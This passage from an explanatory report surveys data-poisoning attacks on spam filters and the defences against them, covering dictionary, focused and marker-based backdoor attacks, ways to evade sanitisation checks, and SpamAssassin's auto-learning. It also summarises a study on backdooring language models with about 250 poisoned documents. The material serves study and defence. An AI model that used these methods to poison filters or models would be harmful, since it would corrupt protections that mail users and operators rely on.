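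If the class averages are 6σ apart, the clean classifier mislabels 0.13 per cent of messages, and shifting its threshold by σ raises this to 1.1 per cent. If they are only 2σ apart, the same shift raises the error from 16 to 26 per cent, because many more messages lie near the threshold. Giving the attacker more room to place examples lets each one move the threshold further and makes a reversal more likely.

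Spam data do badly on both ratios. The attack examples had to stay within the range of values that each feature took in the Enron data, but they could combine extreme values that no real message combines. The attacker therefore has a lot of room compared with the small average difference between ham and spam. Enron's ratio of separation to room is 0.01, well below the attacker's 3 per cent budget, while the ratio for the digits 1 and 7 is well above it. In the two-feature example, whether the ratio was above or below the budget determined whether an attacker could make the filter useless. That result applies only approximately here, because separation in the example is the distance between the class averages rather than the distance along the learned weights.

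A filter's accuracy on clean mail doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability to poisoning. Suya and colleagues made a filtered version of Enron by removing the 3 per cent of messages nearest the decision boundary. This reduced the error before poisoning from 2.9 to 0.2 per cent, but the attack became slightly more damaging. On the Adult dataset, by contrast, the initial error was high and poisoning added little to it.

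The ratios explain the results less well than the table suggests, because they include only test examples that the clean classifier got right. When Suya and colleagues used all the test examples, Adult's ratio of separation to spread dropped from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. They argue that the first calculation is better for predicting new errors caused by poisoning. That is reasonable, but Adult's high ratio depends on leaving out the examples that the clean classifier got wrong.

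They also caution that they have shown only a correlation. Their best evidence for a causal effect comes from an experiment on the digits 1 and 7, in which they extended the permitted range of each pixel tenfold and left the clean data unchanged. The rise in error from poisoning went from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Images with such pixel values could not exist, but the experiment changed only the permitted range. When they tried to reduce the separation between the classes relative to their spread, the separation also fell relative to the permitted range, so that test is harder to interpret.

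The results also do not prove that the digits are safe from better attacks. For the digits 1 and 7, a theoretical upper limit on the error after poisoning is about 20 per cent, far above the 3.6 per cent the attacks achieved. Suya and colleagues suspect the limit is too pessimistic, but could not close the gap.

### More evidence from spam filters

Costa and colleagues tested their attack on logistic regression with eight datasets, including Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 numerical features. They trained on 30 per cent of the messages, about 1,380, and tested on the rest. The number of attack messages ranged from 5 to 20 per cent of the clean training messages. Half were labelled ham and half spam, and the attacker chose their features. The table gives the average accuracy loss over five random splits of the data, with two other datasets for comparison.

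| Attack messages per 100 clean ones | Spambase | Breast cancer diagnosis | Counterfeit banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.0 points | 1.4 points | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 26.7 points | 3.5 points | 17.6 points |
| 15 | 26.5 points | 7.4 points | 21.8 points |
| 20 | 26.7 points | 9.9 points | 28.7 points |

On Spambase, almost all of the drop in accuracy came at the lowest poisoning level, probably because accuracy had little further to fall. About 61 per cent of the messages are ham, so a filter that let everything through would still be right 61 per cent of the time. Costa and colleagues also report that the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when a classifier's verdicts are unrelated to the true labels, was close to 0 from 10 attack messages per 100 upwards. The two measures suggest that the poisoned filter labelled nearly everything ham. That would be an integrity failure,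 the reverse of what the dictionary attack did to SpamBayes.

The lowest poison level already did so much damage that the experiment can't show how little would have been enough. The attacker also had advantages that someone who only sends email lacks. Half the poison needed a ham label, the attacker knew all the training data, and the features could take values that no real message would have. On the other hand, the method finds good attacks but doesn't guarantee that they are the best. For Spambase with 5 attack messages per 100, the solver's bounds show that no attack could raise the loss on the clean training data to more than 6 per cent above the loss from the best attack found.

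The Enron and Spambase experiments suggest that SpamBayes is not the only filter vulnerable to poisoning. They used different messages, features and attacks, and in both, the poison caused far more errors than its share alone would explain. They do not show that the two attacks in the 2008 study would work on a linear filter, because their poison was tailored to each classifier and its training data.

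### Changing what a filter learns about one word

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who only deletes or duplicates existing messages. One of their targets was Bayesian logistic regression for text messages, which gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value.

Carreau and colleagues trained the classifier on 979 text messages, about half of them spam, using 48 common words as features. It classified 86 per cent of the test messages correctly. Before the attack, the probability that "your" had a negative weight, and so counted as evidence of ham, was 0.6 per cent. After 25 deletions and duplications, it was over 90 per cent. For "send", whose weight was initially less certain, ten changes were enough. They report these changes as 2.2 and 0.9 per cent of the training set, but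 25 and 10 out of 979 are 2.6 and 1.0 per cent.

The result is surprising because "your" was still much more common in spam. It originally appeared in 161 spam and 30 ham messages, and 25 changes could not reverse that. A SpamBayes token score based on those messages would start at about 0.85, and no combination of 25 deletions and duplications would bring it below about 0.76. The weight in a logistic model instead measures how much "your" adds to the evidence after the model accounts for the other words. That contribution can be small and uncertain even when the word is clearly more common in spam. So although joint fitting should protect a linear filter from a dictionary attack, it can make the meaning of a single word easier to change.

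Carreau and colleagues report no accuracy after the attack, so the experiment does not show how many messages the altered filter would misclassify. The method that changed the two weights most also disturbed the others. Someone who can only send mail cannot delete training messages, but someone with access to the training data or its labels could.

### Attacks with a marker

Nonlinear classifiers can resist some attacks better than linear ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 8,000 training images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

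The first attack gave randomly chosen images a wrong label. With 20 per cent of the digits mislabelled, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy, the SVM 5.0 and the random forest only 0.8. The second attack was a backdoor. The attacker adds a marker, in this case a small white square in the corner of the image, to some training examples and gives them all the same label, so that the classifier later assigns that label to anything with the marker. With 5 per cent of the training images altered, all three classifiers, including the random forest, assigned the attacker's label to at least 96 per cent of the test images with the square. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed.

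The image results are a poor guide to error rates for mail, and Khan and Abusaqer used a single random sample of each collection, so small differences between classifiers may be due to chance. The difference between the attacks is too large to be explained that way. A classifier that resists random label errors may still be vulnerable to a marker, which in email could be an unusual phrase or a detail of the headers.

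### A neural filter: DeepQuarantine

The security company Kaspersky tested both kinds of attack on DeepQuarantine, a neural network in its own anti-spam system, and published the results on its research site, Securelist, in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* DeepQuarantine holds back suspicious messages so that the system can scan them again later with newer rules. It examines only technical headers: their order, the name of the sender's mail program, and the Message-Id, a code that identifies each message.

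In the scenario, an attacker wants the system to quarantine all mail from a rival company. The attacker finds out what the rival's headers look like and sends Kaspersky's customers spam with similar headers. The body of each message contains blatant advertising or known phishing links, so the rest of the anti-spam system labels it as spam. DeepQuarantine then trains on the headers with that label.

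This solves a problem for the focused attacker, whose messages must resemble legitimate mail but still enter training as spam. Here the label depends largely on the body, but the network learns only from the headers, so the attacker can make the body as spam-like as necessary. However, the attacker must imitate another company's headers, which the Berkeley group's contamination assumption did not allow.

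In the first experiment, the false messages used the rival's domain, header order and mail program, with a random identifier. Once they made up more than about 5 per cent of the training sample, the network had a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's real mail. Securelist notes that for a training set of 100 million messages this would take 5 million attack messages, which the company's monitoring would probably detect.

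In the second experiment, the researchers marked the false messages with a timestamp in the Message-Id, where some mail programs put the time of sending. The timestamp matched the day on which the company would release the new version of the network. With this marker, 0.1 per cent poison was enough to make the network classify the rival's mail from that day as suspicious. In a training set of 100 million, that would still be 100,000 messages. At 1 per cent, the network relied mostly on the timestamp and also quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-Ids began with a timestamp.

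In both experiments, precision (the share of quarantined messages that were spam) and recall (the share of spam that the network caught) hardly changed. Securelist concludes that standard quality measures do not reveal such attacks. One reason is that a single company's mail is a tiny part of the total. Another is that the researchers put the same proportion of false messages in the test sample as in the training sample, so blocking messages with the rival's headers counted as correct in the test. This is realistic for a company that takes its test and training data from the same stream, but a clean test sample with enough of the rival's mail would have exposed the first attack.

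A third experiment used a timestamp one year after the release, and the tests showed no sign of the poison. Securelist reports no trial with mail from that later date, so the experiment shows that the marker stayed hidden but not that it would have worked. The account also covers only one company's headers, and it uses only graphs to show that the network became more likely to treat the rival's mail as spam. Even so, it is useful evidence that a targeted availability attack can work on a neural filter trained on automatically labelled mail.

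### Share or number of messages?

The share of poison is the natural measure for indiscriminate attacks. The Kearns–Li limit depends only on that share, and in a linear filter the combined pull of the clean messages against the poison grows with their number. SpamBayes behaves similarly for words already in its training data. If a word occurs in 1 per cent of ham and no spam, the attacker needs about 50 messages to raise its score to 0.5 when the training set has 5,000 spam messages, and about 500 when it has 50,000.

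The poison share is a misleading measure of an attack's strength when the attack uses a word or marker that clean mail never contains. In SpamBayes, ten attack messages give such a token the same high score whether the rest of the training set holds a thousand messages or ten million, because none of those other messages contain it.

Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues found something similar for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Because they tested backdoors in general language models, their result gives no reason to expect that 250 messages could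 make a large spam filter block ordinary mail.

The names and trade terms in a focused attack fall between these cases because they are rare in clean mail but seldom absent. The number of attack messages matters most when the target is a new customer's name, while their share of the training mail matters more when it is a supplier who writes every day. The timestamp attack on DeepQuarantine might also need only a fixed number of messages, but Securelist reports the poison only as a share and does not compare training samples of different sizes.

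## Defences that screen training mail or adjust the filter

A defender can try to keep attack messages out of the training set, or change the filter so that those messages do less damage. The Berkeley group proposed one defence of each kind in 2008. The first drops messages that make a test filter worse, and the second adjusts the thresholds for the three verdicts. The group developed only the first further.

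### Reject On Negative Impact

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures how training on a message affects a filter's accuracy. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then runs both on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the second filter makes many more mistakes than the first, the defender leaves the message out of the real training set.

Barreno and colleagues give the procedure for a set X of existing training messages and a set Z of new candidates:

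1. Set aside a random part of X as a calibration set C.
2. From the rest of X, draw several pairs of small sets. Each pair has a training set T and a quiz set Q with no messages in common.
3. For each candidate and each pair, train one filter on T and another on T plus the candidate. Count the ham and the spam in Q that each filter labels correctly.
4. Average the change in each count over all the pairs.
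5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every message in C, and calculate the median and standard deviation of each change.
6. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median.

The test is sensitive because the training sets are small. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, one dictionary message would raise the score of a token seen in 50 ham and 5 spam messages only from 0.098 to 0.114. But suppose a filter has trained on just ten ham and ten spam messages, and the quiz set includes a ham message with twenty usable words. The filter has seen ten of these words in one ham message each and has never seen the other ten. It gives the message a score of 0.06 and classifies it as ham. If the filter then trains on one dictionary message that contains all twenty words and is labelled spam, the scores of the first ten words move to 0.48, where SpamBayes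 ignores them, and the scores of the other ten move to 0.75. The ham message now scores 0.94 and is classified as spam.

In their 2008 pilot, Nelson and colleagues drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 five times. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages labelled ham by at least 6.8 on average, or 27 per cent of the 25 ham messages in the validation set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, or 18 per cent.

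Any cut-off between 4.4 and 6.8 would have rejected all the attack mail and none of the ordinary spam. But the group found this gap in the same messages the cut-off was meant to separate, and it did not test ham as candidates. The figure of 4.4 also shows how unstable such a small filter is, since training on one ordinary spam message could make it misclassify nearly a fifth of the ham.

The 2010 evaluation used larger sets and the calibration rule. Barreno and colleagues drew inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. They set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages for calibration and drew three pairs of sets from the rest, with 100 training and 100 quiz messages in each pair.

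RONI rejected every dictionary message, whether it used the Aspell list, the Usenet list or all possible tokens. Each message's effect was more than five standard deviations from the median, well past the cut-off. Under the three attacks, the filter labelled 95 per cent of ham correctly with RONI, compared with 66, 47 and 4.6 per cent without it.

RONI also rejected 2.8 per cent of the ham and 3.1 per cent of the spam in a batch of 1,000 messages that contained no attack mail. If the changes followed a bell curve, fewer than 0.3 per cent of such messages would fall below either cut-off. The actual rate was about ten times higher, perhaps because a few ordinary messages have unusually large effects, or because 50 calibration messages give a poor estimate of the spread.

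Losing these messages made the filter slightly stricter. The share of ham it labelled correctly fell from 97 to 95 per cent, although the article elsewhere gives the first figure as 98. The share of spam it labelled correctly rose from 80 to 87 per cent. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some non-attack messages do the filter more harm than good, possibly because they happen to resemble attack messages.

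### Why RONI misses focused attacks

RONI caught only 7 per cent of focused attack messages when the attacker knew 10 per cent of the target's tokens, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew all of them. The lower figure is not much above the 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam that RONI rejects by mistake. The table shows how the filter labelled the targets of the ten-message attacks after RONI had screened the training mail. The last column gives the share labelled ham without the defence.

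| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Labelled ham | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam | Labelled ham without RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 21% | 2.7% | 78% |
| 30% | 36% | 59% | 4.8% | 30% |
| 50% | 19% | 61% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 19% | 62% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 21% | 13% | 66% | 0.0% |

The first row adds up to nearly 103 per cent, too much for rounding alone, so at least one of its figures is probably wrong. The rest of the table is clear enough. An attacker with full knowledge of the target still got 66 per cent of targets labelled spam with the defence in place, down from 86 per cent without it.

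The quiz set consists of past mail, but a focused attack targets one message that has not arrived yet. In the example of the rival's bid, if none of the quiz messages contain the names that the attacker used, both test filters classify them the same way and RONI measures no harm. A larger quiz set would help only if it contained messages similar to the target.

This explanation fits the finding that the defence catches more attack messages when the attacker knows more. When the attacker guesses more words correctly, more of those words also occur in other people's mail, so the attack does some measurable harm on the quiz set. The attacker's best messages are therefore the easiest to catch, but most of them still get through.

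With full knowledge, RONI removed 25 per cent of the attack messages, and 21 per cent of the targets returned to the inbox. RONI seems to have removed nearly all the messages in some attacks and very few in others, because removing only two or three of the ten messages in every attack would probably have left enough to block most targets. The messages in one attack also share most of their words, so RONI would tend to treat them alike. If so, a target with ordinary vocabulary would have a fair chance of protection, while one full of unusual names would have almost none.

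### The cost of testing every message

RONI increased training time about a hundredfold in the 2010 experiments. For every candidate message, the researchers trained several new filters and ran each one on 100 quiz messages. The article describes three pairs of sets in its account of the experiment but refers to five smaller classifiers when it discusses training time.

Their code was neither optimised nor parallel, and much of the extra work seems avoidable for SpamBayes. The filter stores only counts, so a program could add a candidate's tokens to an existing test filter, classify the quiz messages and then subtract the tokens. It would still have to repeat the classification for every candidate. A learner that fits all its weights together would need at least some refitting for each test.

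RONI may also reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam when they look more like ham than like earlier spam. Training on such an example would make the small test filter less accurate on old mail, even though the real filter needs it to recognise the new spam. Barreno and colleagues do not know how often this would happen.

### Adjusting the thresholds

The group's other defence, the dynamic threshold defence, leaves the attack messages in the training set. It relies on the observation that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham. If an attack added 0.3 to every message score, a ham message at 0.1 would move to 0.4 and a spam message at 0.6 would move to 0.9. The fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 would no longer suit these scores, but the spam would still score higher than the ham, so a new threshold could separate them.

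To find new thresholds, Nelson and colleagues split the training set in half, trained a filter on one half and used it to score the other. For each possible threshold t they calculated

g(t) = S(t) / (S(t) + H(t))

where S(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and H(t) is the number of ham messages that score above it. These are the messages on the wrong side of t, and g is the share of them that are spam. It rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The defender sets the ham threshold where g is 0.05 and the spam threshold where g is 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower range for unsure verdicts.

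With the defence, the filter labelled no ham as spam at any strength of the dictionary attack, and only a moderate amount as unsure. But when attack messages made up 1 per cent of the inbox, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, so the user had to sort it by hand.

The paper does not explain the failure, but it may follow from the formula for g. Suppose the second half of the training set has 2,500 ham and 2,500 spam messages, and 100 of the ham messages score above the spam threshold. Then g can equal 0.95 only if 1,900 spam messages score below the threshold. A small overlap between high-scoring ham and spam is therefore enough to push the threshold above most of the spam. Dictionary attacks create this overlap because they can raise ham scores much more than spam scores. A spam message already at 0.99 can hardly rise further, while a ham message full of rare words can rise from near 0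 to almost 1.

The 2008 paper's conclusion nevertheless counts this as one of "two successful defenses". Nelson is more cautious in his dissertation, where he cites a master's thesis by his colleague Udam Saini and reports that the defence reduced false positives but increased false negatives. The group tested it only on dictionary attacks. It should do little against a focused attack, which raises one message's score above those of other ham and so changes the ranking the defence relies on.

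### A separate component for attack mail

RONI compares new mail with older mail that the defender trusts. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that this requires spare labelled mail and a filter that has already trained on clean data. If the attack messages are already in the original training set, the defender does not know which messages to test against which, and there are too many ways to divide the set to try them all.

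Poison already in the inbox can seriously weaken RONI, even at a low share. Suppose an inbox of 1,000 messages contains ten dictionary messages. About two thirds of RONI's 100-message training sets would include at least one of them. A filter trained on one of those sets would misclassify much of the quiz ham even without the candidate message, so another dictionary message would do less additional damage and might pass the test.

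Miller and colleagues' defence is for naive Bayes filters, which normally use a single set of word frequencies to describe all spam, real and planted alike. The defence describes spam with two sets of frequencies, called components:

P(x | spam) = β₁ · P₁(x) + β₂ · P₂(x)

Here x is the list of word counts in a message, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of x under each component, and β₁ and β₂ are the components' shares of the spam, which add up to 1. One component is meant to describe real spam and the other to describe the attack.

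A standard procedure called expectation-maximisation fits the components. It starts with guesses at each component's word frequencies and uses these to calculate the probability that each message labelled spam came from each component. It then recalculates the frequencies, counting each message towards a component in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

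The initial guess is important. If the filter has already trained on clean mail, the first component starts with the word frequencies of the old spam. The second starts with those of the new spam, giving most weight to messages that the old filter classifies as ham. Without an earlier filter, the first component starts with the word frequencies of all mail labelled spam, including any poison, and the second with those of the ham. After fitting, the defender discards the component whose messages mostly look like ham.

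Miller and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether a second component is justified. BIC scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. In the retraining experiments, the two-component model had the better BIC at every nonzero attack size they tested.

They trained on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, with a vocabulary of 19,080 words, and added up to 100,000 attack messages. Each attack message was as long as a randomly chosen spam message, and they drew its words at random according to their frequency in ham. A stronger version of the attack used only the 8,645 words that were more common in ham than in spam.

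When the filter started with clean mail and was later retrained, the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack messages, and even faster under the stronger attack. With the defence, accuracy stayed at around 90 per cent. The second component captured almost all the attack mail, and in tests of the stronger attack only one attack message was grouped with the real spam. When the original training set was poisoned, the defence did about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against small attacks and much better against large ones.

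These attacks were much larger than those on SpamBayes. The poison share is 56 per cent at 20,000 messages and 86 per cent at 100,000. Ordinary naive Bayes tolerated so much poison partly because the attack messages were short and repeated common words, whose frequencies are hard to change. Miller and colleagues did not test the defence on messages that contain a whole dictionary or on a focused attack.

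A small focused attack would probably be too small for BIC to detect. The usual penalty for 19,080 extra parameters and about 8,000 spam messages is roughly 86,000 units of log-likelihood. Ten attack messages of average length contain about 2,900 words, so the second component would have to make each of those words trillions of times more probable for the attack alone to outweigh the penalty. The defence suits attacks that make up a large part of the spam, but a focused attack can succeed with a small share of it.

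### Data sanitisation and its guarantees

RONI and the mixture model are forms of data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples before training the classifier. The simplest kind removes outliers. The defender represents each message as a list of word counts, averages the lists for ham and for spam to find the centre of each class, and discards the messages furthest from the centre of their class.

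Screening messages by their distance from the spam centre should easily catch a dictionary attack. If the centres have small values for most words, distance grows with the square root of the number of different words in a message. A message with 90,000 different words is then about 300 units from the spam centre, while an ordinary message with 290 is about 17 units away. A focused attack message is about as long as ordinary mail, so it would usually be no further from the centre than real spam.

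An outlier check also limits what an attacker can do to a linear classifier. Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang turned this into a guarantee in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). The argument starts from the fact that training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poison together. Suppose some set of weights θ has a low loss on the clean data, and no poison that passes the check can have a loss above M under θ. If there are ε poison examples for every clean one, then, apart from the penalty on large weights,

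loss of the trained classifier on clean data ≤ loss of θ on clean data + ε · M

The trained classifier's loss on the clean data is part of its total loss, which cannot exceed the total for θ. For example, if θ has an average loss of 0.05, ε is 0.03 and M is 2, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.11. Under the loss that SVMs use, every misclassified example contributes at least 1, so the error rate on the clean data is at most 11 per cent. No attack that passes the check, known or unknown, can push the error rate higher.

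The guarantee for future data assumes stationarity, meaning that future data resemble the training data. This assumption is standard, but mail often violates it. The guarantee also assumes that the outlier check does not remove enough clean data to change the overall distribution.

The outlier check also needs accurate class centres, which an attacker can shift if the defender calculates them from poisoned data. For the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the bound on test error was 7 per cent with the true centres. When the defender calculated the centres from data with 30 per cent poison, the attacker could shift them so that the check accepted more harmful examples, and test error reached 40 per cent.

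### Attacks that pass the checks

The same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, then looked for attacks that sanitisation would miss in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They tested five automatic checks, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class.

| Check | What it discards | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | Examples far from the centre of their class | The attacker keeps the poison within the permitted distance |
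| Slab | Examples far from their centre along the line between the two centres | The attacker adds a second limit for this direction |
| Loss | Examples that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | Clustered poison gives the classifier a reason to fit it |
| Singular value decomposition | Examples that the main patterns in the data do not explain | A cluster of poison becomes one of the patterns |
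| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Each poison example has others close by |

Clusters of poison examples easily fool the last three checks because these checks treat an example as normal if enough others resemble it. Clustering also doesn't weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that any attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression can work with just two distinct poison examples, one per class, copied as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the limits on permitted examples stay fixed and have a suitable shape. A defender could delete exact copies, but the attacker can make small random changes to each one.

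The centre and slab checks are harder to evade because a few poison examples barely move the centres, so the attacker has to search for the most damaging examples within the limits. One of the group's methods speeds up this search by first choosing a bad set of weights for the classifier to learn. The attacker then calculates how strongly the clean data would pull the classifier away from those weights and looks for permitted poison that cancels the pull. On the Enron spam data, this method took 27 seconds to reach a test error of 17 per cent, while another of the group's methods needed nearly five hours.

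Koh and colleagues report that their attacks raised test error on the Enron data from 3 to 24 per cent by adding 3 poison messages for every 100 clean ones, or about 124 to 4,137. Results for individual attacks were slightly lower, with the fast method reaching 22.5 per cent. The slower method reached 21 per cent according to the text and 23 according to the caption of its graph, and a simplified version of it reached 18.3. At 1 per cent poison, or 41 messages, the slower method raised the error to 13 per cent.

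The checks provided some protection. An earlier type of attack, modified only to respect the distance limits, could not push the error above 10 per cent. Suya and colleagues' attacks on an undefended filter raised the error on Enron data by about 32 percentage points with the same proportion of poison, compared with 21 here, though the two studies used different attacks. The distance check provided most of the protection. The slab and loss checks each reduced the damage on the Enron data by a few points, and the other two had almost no effect. Discarding 5 per cent of each class also removes about 200 messages, more than the whole attack contained, and most of them are honest when the attack evades the check.

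Like Costa and colleagues' attacker, these attackers knew the clean training data and could label their poison as ham. Koh and colleagues also consider only automatic checks, so their poison doesn't have to form readable sentences. Someone who read the training mail might notice it.

Outlier checks are no more reliable against targeted attacks. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested one on photographs, with an attack designed to make a neural network misclassify a chosen image. When the check discarded 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with the 200 expected from discarding images at random. One reason, given in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), is that inputs that look alike can change a model's weights in very different directions, so an example's appearance is a poor guide to its effect. RONI measures that effect directly,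 but on the wrong messages when the attack has a single target.

### Recent defences and the data they trust

Researchers are still developing defences of this kind, and two recent ones were tested on images rather than mail. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) studies an attack that blends real examples of one class into new examples, then labels these as the other class. The blends cluster near the centre of the class they imitate.

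Their first defence reverses the nearest-neighbour check in the table above. It discards examples that are unusually close to their neighbours, because the poison forms a tight cluster. A second defence compares the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours with the most common label among twice as many neighbours, and discards the example if the two differ. Neither needs trusted data, but the defender must choose settings such as the distance limit. The first defence found every poisoned image in two standard collections with no false alarms, and the second was less precise.

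These perfect scores are little evidence of how the defences would perform against other attacks, because Gulciftci and Gursoy designed them around known features of this one. An attacker who learned of the distance limit could spread the poison out a little to avoid it. The method would also suit mail poorly, because unpoisoned training data contain many tight clusters. Spammers send thousands of near-copies of the same advertisement, and a filter that discarded them all would lose much of the spam it needs to learn from.

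*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. The method compares every other training example with the verified ones and averages the experts' verdicts, giving more weight to more similar examples. A neural network trained on a separate image collection measures the similarity. The method doesn't need to fit anything to the verified set, which would be too small for that.

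On one standard image collection, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks on a single target. The attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time, and the defence discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. Han and colleagues found that even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped substantially.

They also sort earlier defences by what the defender must already know. The comparison below applies the same criterion to the defences in this section.

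| Defence | Trusted data it needs | Data used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | Earlier mail with correct labels and no poison | Mail |
| Dynamic thresholds | None | Mail |
| Mixture model, when retraining | Clean ham and spam from earlier training | Mail |
| Mixture model, in first training | Clean ham | Mail |
| Distance from the class centre | None, but poison can move the centres | Mail, film reviews and images |
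| Gulciftci and Gursoy's two neighbour checks | None | Images |
| SAGE | A small set verified as clean or poisoned | Images |

A trusted set helps only if it is clean. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five defences that rely on such sets all failed when less than 1 per cent of the supposedly clean examples were poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of the defences perform worse than guessing. Professional inspectors checking by eye missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

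Focused attack messages pose a similar problem to the images that the inspectors missed, so SAGE's use of verified poison might also help with mail. The messages in one focused attack share most of their words, so a defender who recognised one could search the training mail for the rest. Nobody has reported testing SAGE on mail, and it would need a new similarity measure for text.

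## Retraining on users' mail and reports

A filter's owner decides which incoming messages the filter trains on and where their labels come from. The filter can train on all mail, on its own mistakes, on messages that software has labelled, or on messages that users have reported as "spam" or "not spam". An attacker has to do something different in each case.

### Training on everything received

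If the filter trains on all incoming mail, the attacker only has to send messages to get them into the training set. With N clean messages, a poison share of p takes

pN / (1 − p)

attack messages. The division by 1 − p is needed because the attack messages also enlarge the training set. The table gives the results to the nearest whole message.

| Clean training messages | 0.1% share | 1% share | 5% share |
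|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 101 | 526 |
| 1 million | 1,001 | 10,101 | 52,632 |
| 100 million | 100,100 | 1,010,101 | 5,263,158 |

Anyone can send ten messages by hand, but sending five million would take a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) or another bulk-mailing method.

The formula gives what an attacker needs to reach a share once. How long the effect lasts depends on what the filter's owner does with old training mail. Some owners keep a sliding window, such as the last ten weeks, and others keep an archive that grows indefinitely. SpamAssassin offers an option in between. It can automatically delete old tokens when its database grows past a limit, according to *Learning Settings*, a manual from the vendor Danami.

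Suppose a user receives 1,000 messages a week, half of them spam, and has ten weeks of training mail. An attacker sends 101 messages, which the user marks as spam. Each contains the name of a company that has never written to the user and a trade term that occurs in 1 per cent of the user's ham and 0.1 per cent of the spam. The table shows the token scores if the user sends no further corrections and the company doesn't write.

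| Weeks since the attack | Archive: trade term | Archive: company name | Ten-week window: trade term | Ten-week window: company name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.30 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the archive, the poison share falls from 1 per cent to 0.16 per cent over the year, and new ham slowly restores the trade term's score. The company name's score doesn't change because no other mail contains the name. If the company wrote just after the attack and the user moved its messages out of the spam folder, it would take about 100 of them, added to training as ham, to bring the name's score back to 0.5. A focused attack on a new correspondent can therefore last indefinitely in an archive, while a window drops the poison after ten weeks.

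Under either policy, the attacker has to send about ten messages a week to keep the share at 1 per cent. A shorter window reduces the number of messages needed at the start, since ten are enough to poison a single week's mail, but the attacker then has to send them again every week.

### Training on errors only

Some owners train the filter only on messages that it labelled wrongly or marked as unsure, which makes the training set much smaller. In the 2010 Berkeley experiments, a clean filter labelled 97 per cent of ham and 80 per cent of spam correctly. At those rates, 10,000 messages, half of them spam, would supply only 150 ham and 1,000 spam messages for training, and 12 attack messages would make up about 1 per cent of the training set. The Berkeley filter had trained on all its mail, so a filter trained selectively would have somewhat different error rates.

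A filter that trains only on its errors stops learning from attack messages once it classifies them as spam, which should limit the dictionary attack. After ten attack messages, a word that was new to SpamBayes has a score of 0.955, and each message contains tens of thousands of such words. These words would soon fill most of the 150 places that SpamBayes uses to score a message, so the filter would label further copies as spam and learn nothing from them.

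This gives less protection against a focused attack, because the attack messages resemble the target. By the time the filter recognises them from the words they share with the target, it will probably block the target too. Adding an advertisement to the messages would now hurt the attacker, since the filter might recognise the advertisement before it had learned much about the other words. Pseudospam has a different problem, because the filter learns from a harmless-looking message only if it first fails to label the message ham and the user then corrects it.

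These predictions follow from the scoring formulas, and an experiment might show that the filter stops learning sooner or later than they suggest.

### The filter's own verdicts

SpamAssassin can label its own training mail without asking the user. It applies many rules to a message, adds up the points, and by default marks the message as spam at 5 points. Automatic learning then trains the learned component on messages with very low or very high totals. According to SpamAssassin's documentation, in a version dated January 2025, by default it learns a message as ham if it scores below 0.1 and as spam if it scores above 12.0. To be learned as spam, a message also needs at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body.

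SpamAssassin learns automatically by default, according to *Basic Configuration*, a page on the project's wiki. The page gives the default spam threshold as 6.0, which the documentation lists as the lowest value that works.

The point total that decides whether a message is used for automatic learning excludes points from the learned component. Otherwise, a poisoned filter that blocked a legitimate message could then learn that message as spam, which would make its error worse.

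An attacker can still get a message labeled spam or non-spam without a user's help. To get the spam label, the attacker puts enough obvious advertising and suspicious header details in the message to push its score past 12 points, then adds the words to be poisoned.

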